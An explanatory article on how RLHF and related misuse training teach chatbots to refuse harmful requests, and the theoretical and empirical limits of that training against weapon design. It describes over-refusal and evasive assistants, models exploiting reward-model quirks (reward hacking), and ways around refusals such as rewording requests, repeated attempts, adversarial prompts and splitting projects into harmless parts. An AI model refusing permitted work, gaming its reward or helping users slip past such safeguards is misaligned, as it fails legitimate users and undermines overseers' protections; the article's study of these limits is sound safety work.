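# Training AI Systems with Human Feedback to Refuse Misuse, and Its Limits Against Weapon Design

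## What misuse training is and what it is meant to stop

Misuse training is any training that makes an AI model less likely to help its users do harm. AI companies apply it to the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of it starts from the judgements of raters, people the companies pay to compare or score a model's answers. Raters give low scores to answers that would help someone hurt others, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. A model trained this way will normally refuse an outright request for help poisoning a neighbour. It is less clear whether the same training stops someone from using the model to design a weapon, because people who want weapons don't all ask outright, and some of them know far more about the subject than the raters do.

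### What pretraining leaves in a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, roughly a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model rather than by writing rules. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

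Language models pick up facts as they learn to predict text, so they can acquire dangerous knowledge without anyone adding it on purpose. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions, so models absorb virology and genetic engineering alongside everything else.

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text, whether that text is helpful or harmful. If a freshly pretrained model is given a question about wine stains, it will continue the page the question might have come from, perhaps with an answer, perhaps with more questions about laundry. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, points out that the internet holds plenty of harmful and untrue material, which a model that predicts internet text can reproduce. Some recent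 pretrained models decline a fair share of harmful requests, possibly because the web now contains so many chatbot refusals, but they decline less often than models with further training.

Teaching the model to follow instructions doesn't fix this, and may make it worse. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, warned that a perfectly helpful model would follow even the most malicious instructions. Misuse training is meant to counteract that helpfulness.

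Instead of training a model to refuse, developers can filter dangerous material out of the text before pretraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the same control methods could serve censors, argues that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless later training or the user supplies it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is less confident. In its taxonomy of safeguards, it warns that a model can infer dangerous things from combinations of harmless ones, and that heavy filtering can remove knowledge about pathogens that also supports vaccine work. The Forum describes refusal training as changing a model's surface behaviour without altering its capabilities, so a model that declines a question may well still know the answer.

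### Refusals, and requests that could go either way

Suppose a rater compares two answers about getting red wine out of a carpet and prefers the one with clear steps to the one that rambles. The developer uses many such judgements to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The same method can teach the model to decline harmful requests. If a user asks for a forged doctor's note to get out of work, a rater who follows the company's rules will prefer the answer that declines, which is called a refusal.

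Many requests are not clearly safe or unsafe. People who ask how to open a lock without its key are usually locked out of their own property, but occasionally they are burglars. Requests and knowledge that can serve both harmless and harmful ends are called dual-use. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described how it trained GPT-5 to answer clearly safe requests completely, refuse clearly unsafe ones, and give only the harmless part of the help for dual-use ones. This approach works tolerably for locks but is harder to apply to biology because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes, a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may be equally able to identify a therapy.

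Training a model to be wary also makes it decline some legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. This can happen when the model reacts to a single word and misses the purpose of the request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, use a tourist's question about where to "shoot" a good photo.

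There is little good evidence that models which refuse too much are safer, so a high refusal count is not a reliable sign that a model is hard to misuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation (−0.032) between a model's over-refusal and how often it complied with harmful requests. With so few models, though, a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction would still be compatible with that result.

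Uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than without it, is what matters for weapons. In a harmless analogue, forty people who have never baked bread each make a loaf, and a baker scores the loaves. Half of the people can use the internet, and the other half can use the internet and a chatbot. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores. If the internet-only group bakes good bread, the chatbot has added little. Anthropic uses the internet as its baseline because it is the alternative that a would-be attacker can most easily reach.

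"Uplift" also has a looser meaning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes real cases that the company disrupted, in which investigators estimate uplift from the speed, scale and depth that AI seems to have added to an operation. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, because real cases have no comparison group.

### Who is asking

Misuse training is best suited to curious or impulsive people, such as a teenager who has just watched a film about a poisoner or someone furious with an ex-partner. They ask their question without disguising it, so the problem is evident from the request itself, and a refusal may well stop them. But many of them would never have gone further, so the number of harms prevented is probably much smaller than the number of refusals.

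A novice with intent has a goal and some patience but little training. A refusal is only an obstacle to this person, who can ask again, try another company's model or go back to a search engine. Developers have focused on this user in much of their work on biological weapons risk. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

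A skilled team has expertise, often equipment, and good reason to keep quiet about its work. Anthropic points out that open malicious intent is often evidence of an unsophisticated actor. Sophisticated actors know that AI companies are watching, and they rely on the dual-use nature of biology for plausible deniability. Even the person asking the questions may not know their purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A rater who read these researchers' questions one at a time would have found little to object to.

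It now seems less likely that such teams are too expert to gain much from a chatbot. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing dispute over whether AI mainly makes existing experts faster or mainly enables novices to do work they couldn't do before. This matters because, if experts gain most, training a model to decline openly harmful requests leaves most of the danger in place.

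Developers are also trying to train models to handle less obvious cases. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handles severe cases more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the harm emerges from the wider context rather than an explicit request. This is the right aim, but a model can only use the context it is given, and a skilled team trying to misuse it chooses what to include.

### From text to a working weapon

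What a model could contribute depends on the type of weapon. Biological weapons, which use living agents or toxins, worry developers most because an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target. Chemical weapons poison people but don't spread in that way, and evaluators have given them less attention. Explosives have even more local effects. Conventional military weapons include missiles, armed drones and the software that steers and aims them. Anthropic notes that improving these weapons has typically taken experienced analysts or highly trained engineers.

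Even with complete and correct instructions, someone making a biological or chemical weapon has to obtain regulated materials and suitable equipment, then carry out a long procedure without ruining it. They also need tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. Experts who doubt that AI has changed the danger much tend to base their argument on these barriers.

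The barriers are real, but some are lower than they used to be. Anthropic argues that cheaper materials and standardised laboratory equipment have eroded what was once a natural protection. AI systems can also supply some of the practical knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge but much weaker evidence that an untrained person could use it, because diagnosing a failed experiment on a test is different from getting a novice to carry it out correctly.

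With conventional weapons, the text a model writes can be part of the weapon. A model that writes missile guidance code has built a component of the missile, whereas a model that explains a laboratory procedure has only described a step. Hardware and testing remain obstacles, though. A group that Anthropic caught writing guidance software with Claude test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

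This makes it harder to draw conclusions from the absence of disasters. If nobody has yet built a mass-casualty weapon with a chatbot's help, the reason might be misuse training, the difficulty of laboratory work, or the small number of people who want to try.

### The safeguards around the model

Misuse training changes the model itself. Companies also surround the model with other protections, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from a research group on AI governance, sorts current practice into five kinds: filtering the pretraining text, training after pretraining, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. The ones that matter most for reading the evidence are these:

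- Classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them, whatever the main model would have done. They also block some legitimate science.
- Account checks establish who a user is or where they are connecting from, though determined people can evade them and honest ones may object to the loss of privacy.
- Human review means that staff investigate accounts whose use looks suspicious and can ban them, often after the model has already answered.
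- Trusted access gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked, which shuts out honest researchers who can't get through the vetting.

Some protection comes from outside the AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that not all of them do.

Developers combine these measures. For cyberattacks, OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers, later detection and the disruption of hostile accounts as layers of one system. Layering is sensible, but it makes the effect of any one layer hard to see. When a finished product gives no help with a weapon, the trained model may have declined, or a classifier may have blocked an answer the model would otherwise have given. Anthropic reports that a classifier blocked a grant application for risky virus research in May 2026. This shows that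 the classifier worked, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without it.

The same company argues that its own classifiers can't allow all the benefit and prevent all the harm, because nobody can reliably tell a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. If the argument is right about classifiers, it probably also applies to trained refusals, which have to handle the same requests with no better information about who is asking.

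### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what a learned penalty could or couldn't stop even if the raters never made a mistake. Studies of real raters measure how far they fall short of that by testing whether they agree with one another and whether they would recognise a dangerous answer in a field they never studied. Training experiments change one part of the training and compare the resulting models, so they give the clearest evidence of what misuse training itself adds.

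Tests of finished models measure whether the product gives out prohibited help, often with several safeguards running at once. A standard list of harmful prompts imitates the curious person who asks openly. An expert adversary test, in which skilled people try to obtain prohibited help, more closely imitates the determined user. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, another question is whether the training still works after a user retrains the model.

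None of this measures whether anyone gets closer to a weapon. Trials with human participants can partly measure that, but laws and treaties restrict experiments with real weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. Experts use their judgement to estimate some of what the trials can't measure. Records of real use, from news reports to companies' own investigations, show what people asked for and what they got, but they leave out anyone who went unnoticed.

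## How human ratings become a penalty on harmful answers

Raters' choices between answers affect the model only after the developer turns thousands of them into a scoring rule and trains the model to score well on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of this procedure in 2022. Later methods keep much of its structure but use other AI models for more of the judging.

### From a choice to a score

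The developer begins by collecting prompts, the requests that the model will practise on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote others. The contractors also wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those answers to give the later stages a reasonable starting point.

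Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt. Language models choose words partly at random, so the answers can differ a lot. For the forged doctor's note, one answer might be the note and the other a polite refusal, and the rater prefers the refusal. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which is quicker because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

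The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single number instead of the next word. If answer A gets the score r_A and answer B gets r_B, the usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either. The formula predicts that raters will choose the refusal over the forged note 88% of the time if it scores 2 points higher, and 99.75% of the time if it scores 6 points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions.

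The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to reduce the error −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the pairs. The error is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.0025 when the rater's choice scores 6 points higher, and about 6 when it scores 6 points lower. The fitting therefore corrects the model most strongly on pairs where it scores the rejected response far higher.

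The trained reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. If raters gave low ratings to enough forged doctor's notes, the model will probably give a low score to a forged letter from a landlord too. Developers depend on this because they could not pay people to read every answer that the next stage produces.

### From a score to a changed model

In the last stage, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this at Anthropic with about 506,000 prompts, 369,000 of which another language model had written.

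If the score were all that counted, the model might drift towards peculiar text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model:

objective = expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's answers have shifted from the starting model's. Each answer has a ratio, which is the new model's probability of giving it divided by the starting model's. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the new model gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized.

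An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the exact solution. Take each answer's old probability, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by whatever total Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Call the result the target. With a little rearranging, the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence between the new model and the target. Training can't alter Z, and a divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is the one that matches the target:

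new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Now suppose that the starting model writes the forged note 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Set β to 1, give the note a score of 0 and give the refusal a score of 6. The note keeps its weight of 0.9. The refusal's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × exp(6), or about 40.3. The note's share of the total is 0.9 / 41.2, so the harmful answer falls from 90% to about 2.2%. Other gaps give other results:

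| Reward gap in favour of refusing | Raters predicted to prefer the refusal | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 98% | 14% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.3% |

At a gap of 2, raters strongly favour the refusal, but the trained model still writes the note more than half the time because it was so likely to write it before training. At a gap of 0, training doesn't change how often the model writes the note. This happens when a harmful request looks innocent to the raters, so the reward model fitted to their ratings scores the note and the refusal equally.

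The harmful answer also keeps some probability. With a gap of 6, refusing every time would add 0.13 to the expected reward but 0.15 to the divergence, which outweighs the gain. More generally, exp(r/β) is always above zero, so no finite gap can reduce a probability to zero.

These percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how a real chatbot behaves. Bai and colleagues set their equivalent of β to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so it lowered the score by less than a tenth of a point. They suspected that this deduction was unnecessary. With a β that small, the formula would give the forged note a probability of practically zero. But the formula describes a perfectly trained model, whereas real training stops after a limited number of steps and covers only a sample of what people might ask.

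Developers can also use the formula to skip the reward model, though they still need raters to choose between answers. As *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) explains, the formula lets them write an answer's reward in terms of its old and new probabilities plus a term containing Z. That term cancels when they compare two answers to the same prompt, so they can fit the language model directly to the raters' choices.

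### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic provide the best early example of using raters' judgements to train a model against misuse, partly because they were open about what went wrong. They gave paid raters recruited online two tasks. In one, raters asked the model for help with everyday writing and questions, and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to get the model to do harm, for instance by helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. Training then treated the other answer as the better one. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let the raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

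Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model fitted only to the choices for one goal did much worse than chance at predicting the choices for the other. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to someone who wants a forged note is a convincing forgery. The assistants that Anthropic trained for helpfulness alone were also far easier to provoke into giving harmful answers.

Fitting one reward model to both the helpfulness and the harmlessness choices worked better, especially with large models. In one test, the researchers gave the harmlessness choices ten times their normal weight. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. The researchers think larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, which would let the models apply a different standard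 to each.

Many of the early assistants were evasive and gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how they had collected the data. Replying "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on a harmful prompt, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. Because raters in the second task always picked the worse answer and continued the conversation from it, the data contained many replies to avoid but few examples of a thoughtful reply to someone with bad intentions. The researchers called the missing skill "hostage negotiation", which meant explaining what is wrong with the request and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

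A flat refusal would stop a would-be poisoner just as well as a thoughtful refusal would, but an assistant that avoids every sensitive subject is of little use to people with legitimate questions, such as toxicologists and nurses. Developers therefore have good reasons to make such a model less restrictive, and each time they do, they have to decide again what it should refuse.

The study also found that a reward model becomes less reliable the longer a developer trains an assistant against it. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained an assistant against only one of them. The two reward models gave the assistant similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, probably because the assistant had started to exploit that reward model's quirks instead of getting better.

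From the start, the reward models missed some errors. In one test, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance and a suggestion to search the web. The other was fluent and detailed but got the number of electors wrong, and the reward model scored it much higher. Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback stops penalising errors properly once they become subtle enough. The same should be true of harm, because a rater who doesn't realise that an answer would help with a weapon has no reason to mark it down.

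Nothing in the procedure guarantees that it makes a model safer. Bai and colleagues recall a 2019 accident in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on human preferences. The resulting model wrote fluent text with a relentlessly negative tone. Someone who controls the training can reverse the reward on purpose.

### Telling raters what counts as harm

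Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their ability to spot potentially harmful answers. At first they asked the contractors to label such answers, but they stopped because this required too much guesswork about how people would eventually use the text. This is a dual-use problem, since a rater who sees only a paragraph about ventilation can't tell whether it is for an architect or for someone planning to release a gas.

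OpenAI also put helpfulness first when it trained InstructGPT, even when a request was potentially harmful. It asked the contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT is good evidence that RLHF changes a model's behaviour, but its training was barely aimed at preventing misuse.

One response was to give raters narrower questions. The developers of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, divided the general aim of good behaviour into detailed rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that Sparrow broke the rules 8% of the time when people tried to make it do so. This approach took a lot of human work, as the project collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, according to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024).

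For GPT-4, OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the models were still brittle after this training and sometimes misbehaved where the contractors' instructions had been too vague. OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward, a GPT-4 classifier that checked answers against rules. The classifier rewarded refusals of prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmful and answers to prompts that it knew to be safe. Human reviewers still helped sort the prompts into categories.

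### Letting a model do the judging

By the end of 2022, Anthropic was testing whether it could train a harmless assistant without human judgements of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those judgements with 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

In the first stage of training, a model trained only to be helpful responds to a prompt meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The developers pick a principle at random, ask the model to criticise its answer in light of it, and then ask for a rewrite. They do this four times for each prompt and train a fresh pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses between them. One principle it applies is to choose what "a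 wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The rest is ordinary RLHF, using 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people.

Human raters judged the new assistant less harmful than the ones trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method. Anthropic told these raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, whereas the raters who produced the older training data had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer idea of what Anthropic wanted, which human raters could also have followed. With too much training, the new assistant became harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

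Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful answer leaves the model too much discretion. They broke their policy into small statements that are either true or false of an answer: that it contains an apology, that it refuses, that it criticises the user. A second language model, the grader, estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The training reward is then

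total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ comes from the grader's estimates and each w is a weight. The researchers set the weights so that, on a request the model should decline, a short and polite refusal scores more than a preachy one, and any refusal scores more than the forbidden content. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model on human ratings of answers to the same prompts. These raters knew the policy and had months of practice, but the first model refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers had asked for varied answers to each prompt but hadn't said how many should be refusals. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal that the raters had marked down, so the reward model scored refusing a safe request almost as highly as answering it. The safety ratings were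 only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the problem by manually adding a badly rated refusal to every safe prompt.

With that correction, both methods worked, but the resulting models made different mistakes. In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the model trained on human ratings produced no forbidden content but refused about 15% of safe requests. The model trained on rules refused 3% of safe requests, but about 3% of its answers contained forbidden content. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, automatic checkers found forbidden content in 0.2% to 1.2% of the answers from the model trained on human ratings and in 4.0% to 4.8% of those from the model trained on rules, depending on the checker.

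Mu and colleagues count this as a win for rules because their overall score gives equal importance to avoiding forbidden content and avoiding needless refusals. That balance is reasonable for most chatbot requests but wrong for weapons, where one detailed answer could do far more damage than many needless refusals. A developer could shift the balance by changing the weights. In a smaller test with much heavier fixed weights, the rules produced about as little forbidden content as the human ratings did, with fewer needless refusals. The experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons.

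The method also depends on a capable grader. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader classified 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%, which is worse than guessing. Mu and colleagues warn that using models instead of people to judge answers reduces human supervision and may magnify the models' biases.

### Teaching the model the policy itself

With human ratings, constitutional principles or rule-based rewards, the policy shapes the scores, but developers don't teach the model the policy's text. The model has to infer the policy from which answers score well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this wastes data and leaves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests poorly defined. OpenAI instead taught the policy directly to its reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

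OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy before each training prompt, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model, also given the policy, filters out poor results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. A final round of reinforcement learning uses the same reward model. The method requires people to write the policy but not to write or label the answers.

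OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting malicious prompts and at answering harmless ones. This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, could also generate long reasoning before answering, which might have improved the results of any kind of safety training.

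Other researchers have tried to reproduce the approach. *STAR-1* (2025) notes that earlier studies hadn't supplied the policies or training data needed to apply it. Its researchers wrote their own policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states an objective and gives rules for responding. A model sorted the requests into the categories and wrote the reasoning and answers, so here too people contributed mostly through the rules.

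For weapons, a written policy has an advantage over ratings. A biosecurity specialist can write a rule once and the model can apply it to every conversation, whereas a company could never hire enough specialists to rate every answer. But the model still has to recognise that a request falls under the rule, which is hard when the request looks like ordinary science. OpenAI has since also changed what it rewards, using safe-completion training that lets GPT-5 give partial, harmless help.

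### What people still do

Fewer people now judge individual answers, and more of the human work goes into writing the rules and checking the models that apply them. Each human decision matters more as a result, because a gap in the rules affects every answer a model scores with them, while a rater's mistake affects one comparison among many thousands.

The companies write the policies themselves. Anthropic's current Constitution for its Claude models is much more than a list of 16 principles for choosing between answers, and it requires Claude to obey certain hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 report on the model's testing, Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 was the first of its models to criticise that requirement.

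People also settle hard cases and check the automatic graders. In their work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand, then kept rewriting the grader's instructions until its labels matched their own. They also compared human and automatic labels for the training prompts. Human labellers agreed with the automatic system on 85% of the prompts it marked as safe to answer and 90% of those it marked for outright refusal. Some of the disagreements may have been human errors.

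Paid workers are also still involved. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both have a section on crowd workers. It is harder to tell what share of the harm judgements behind a 2026 model comes from people, and it probably varies with the type of harm.

Skilled people also try to make the models misbehave. OpenAI used automated attacks extensively to find weaknesses in GPT-5.6, but when it compared that model with GPT-6 Astra, it included difficult requests from both human testers and real users. Requests from real users matter because raters and policy writers cannot foresee everything people will ask.

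Staff who review suspicious accounts after a model is released can read weeks of conversations from the same account, whereas a rater comparing two answers usually sees only one conversation.

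## What theory says a learned penalty can and cannot stop

Better raters and clearer rules would fix some of the weaknesses of misuse training. In 2023, Casper and colleagues separated the problems of RLHF that more careful engineering can fix from those it can't. As Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) summarise the distinction in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, developers can improve a faulty reward model, but people can't reliably judge outputs that exceed human skill or whose effects take a long time to appear.

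Misuse training would have limits even if every rating were correct. Five arguments about these limits are relevant to weapons. None shows that the training is useless, and the replies to them are stronger for some kinds of user than for others.

### Harm that the reward model can't see

Training makes an answer less likely only if the reward model scores it below the alternatives, and the score can reflect only what the reward model detects in the text. A harmful answer therefore goes unpenalized if the reward model detects no harm in it.

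In the earlier example of the forged doctor's note, a reward gap of 6 cut the probability of the harmful answer from 90% to 2.2%. Now suppose that the request doesn't reveal the user's purpose and the gap shrinks to 1. The refusal's weight rises only from 0.1 to 0.1 × exp(1), or about 0.27. The probability of the harmful answer is then 0.9 / 1.17, or about 77%, even though raters would still prefer the refusal 73% of the time.

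The developer could train harder by lowering β, but this also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, a gap of 1 would cut the note to about 0.04%. If the reward model slightly prefers the note, with a gap of 1 in the wrong direction, the same setting makes the note practically certain. The reward model is quite likely to make this mistake when a request looks innocent, because it has also learned that people prefer helpful answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) connects such aggressive training on an imperfect score with reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the score.

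The wording of a request can change whether a model refuses it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI gave o3 two versions of a question about pyrotechnics that asked for exactly the same information. The model fully answered the neutral version and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Over-refusal may have a related cause. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models learn to refuse harmless phrasing that happened to appear in harmful training requests. If so, the model has partly learned what harmful requests sound like, so a careful person can avoid a refusal by rewording a harmful request, and an honest person can trigger one by accident.

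There is also a mathematical limit on recognising harmful software. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour is acceptable. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly cover real computers, whose memory is finite. It also doesn't stop a reward model from being right about most programs. But the practical version of this problem has made viruses hard to detect for decades, and it applies to weapons software too.

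More encouragingly, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that a model can learn a good general policy from limited feedback. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of feedback, so four times as much feedback would halve it. However, the proof requires the feedback to cover the features that matter. That is easy enough for forged notes, but harder for disguised weapons work, because somebody would first have to know which features distinguish it from ordinary research. The paper also warns that relying on such guarantees in safety-critical areas could lead people to underestimate errors.

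### What training leaves behind

No finite reward gap can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero, so someone who tries often enough should eventually get one. Dutt and colleagues call such training "support-preserving" because it doesn't change the set of possible answers, known as the support.

With a 2.2% chance per attempt, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰, or about 89%. But a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. At one in a billion per attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is about one in ten million.

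Real attempts aren't independent either. An average of 2.2% could mean that every request has a 2.2% chance of success, or that one request in 45 always succeeds and the others always fail. In the second case, someone who repeats the same request 100 times gains nothing after the first try. A person might also do better than the calculation suggests by learning from each refusal, and will do worse if the company bans their account after ten attempts.

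Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a stronger result that doesn't depend on luck. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

The weight α is the bad part's share before the user has typed anything. A prompt shifts the weights, because text that is more typical of the bad part makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. Let d be the least amount by which a sentence typical of the bad part raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour, on average. The theorem then guarantees that some prompt will bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's worst guaranteed level, on a scale from −1 to +1, with a length in sentences of

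(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

If α is 2.2%, ε is 0.1 and d is 5, the formula gives a required length of 1.5 sentences. That value of d is at the low end of Wolf and colleagues' estimates for real models. If further training makes α a million times smaller, the required length rises to 4.3 sentences. Reducing the bad part's weight makes the model harder to misuse, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of the reduction.

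Wolf and colleagues assume a good deal to get this far:

- The model really does divide into two such parts, and the bad one behaves badly after any prompt.
- The parts stay distinguishable however long the text gets.
- Every sentence has a true score for how good or bad it is.
- The model's parameters are fixed, and nothing outside the model blocks the prompt or the answer.

The result also covers only the next sentence, not a long and accurate document. In their main experiments, the researchers made a version of Llama 2 disagreeable or hostile to immigration. They couldn't extract the bad part of the model, so they used a specially trained model as a stand-in. The model moved towards the bad behaviour after a few sentences, much as the theory predicts. But almost any language model can produce a hostile opinion, whereas a useful answer about a weapon has to be correct. The theorem is about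 whether a model will misbehave, and misbehaving doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

Refusal training probably leaves most of the knowledge in place. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models' cultural knowledge at successive stages of training. Models refused sensitive questions more often as training progressed, but their average accuracy score on those questions also rose, from about 0.48 after pretraining to 0.66 after the full training. *The Alignment Veto* calls this "gating rather than erasure". Some of the rise could come from models declining questions they would have got wrong, but a rise would be surprising if training had destroyed the knowledge.

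Dutt and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining harm with filters that choose among a model's answers. More filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers, but for every model and type of filter the rate levelled off above zero. This evidence is limited because they used keywords to identify harmful answers, so some of the answers they counted may have been harmless, and because a company's classifiers may well be better than the filters in the experiment. A 2026 survey of the theory, *Beyond the Black Box*, still treats the mathematical possibility of robust alignment as an open question.

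### Harmless answers that add up to a harmful whole

A rater who judges one answer at a time can mark down only answers that are harmful on their own. Some harmful projects consist entirely of parts that are individually harmless and that honest people need. Even accurate ratings of single answers therefore cannot stop all such projects without also denying those parts to honest people.

Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme case of this, in which any forbidden text is made of permitted letters. They explain that this example is less alarming than it seems, because a user who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. In general, the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. They add that a user might sometimes learn the structure from the model itself, so the expertise required may fall as models improve.

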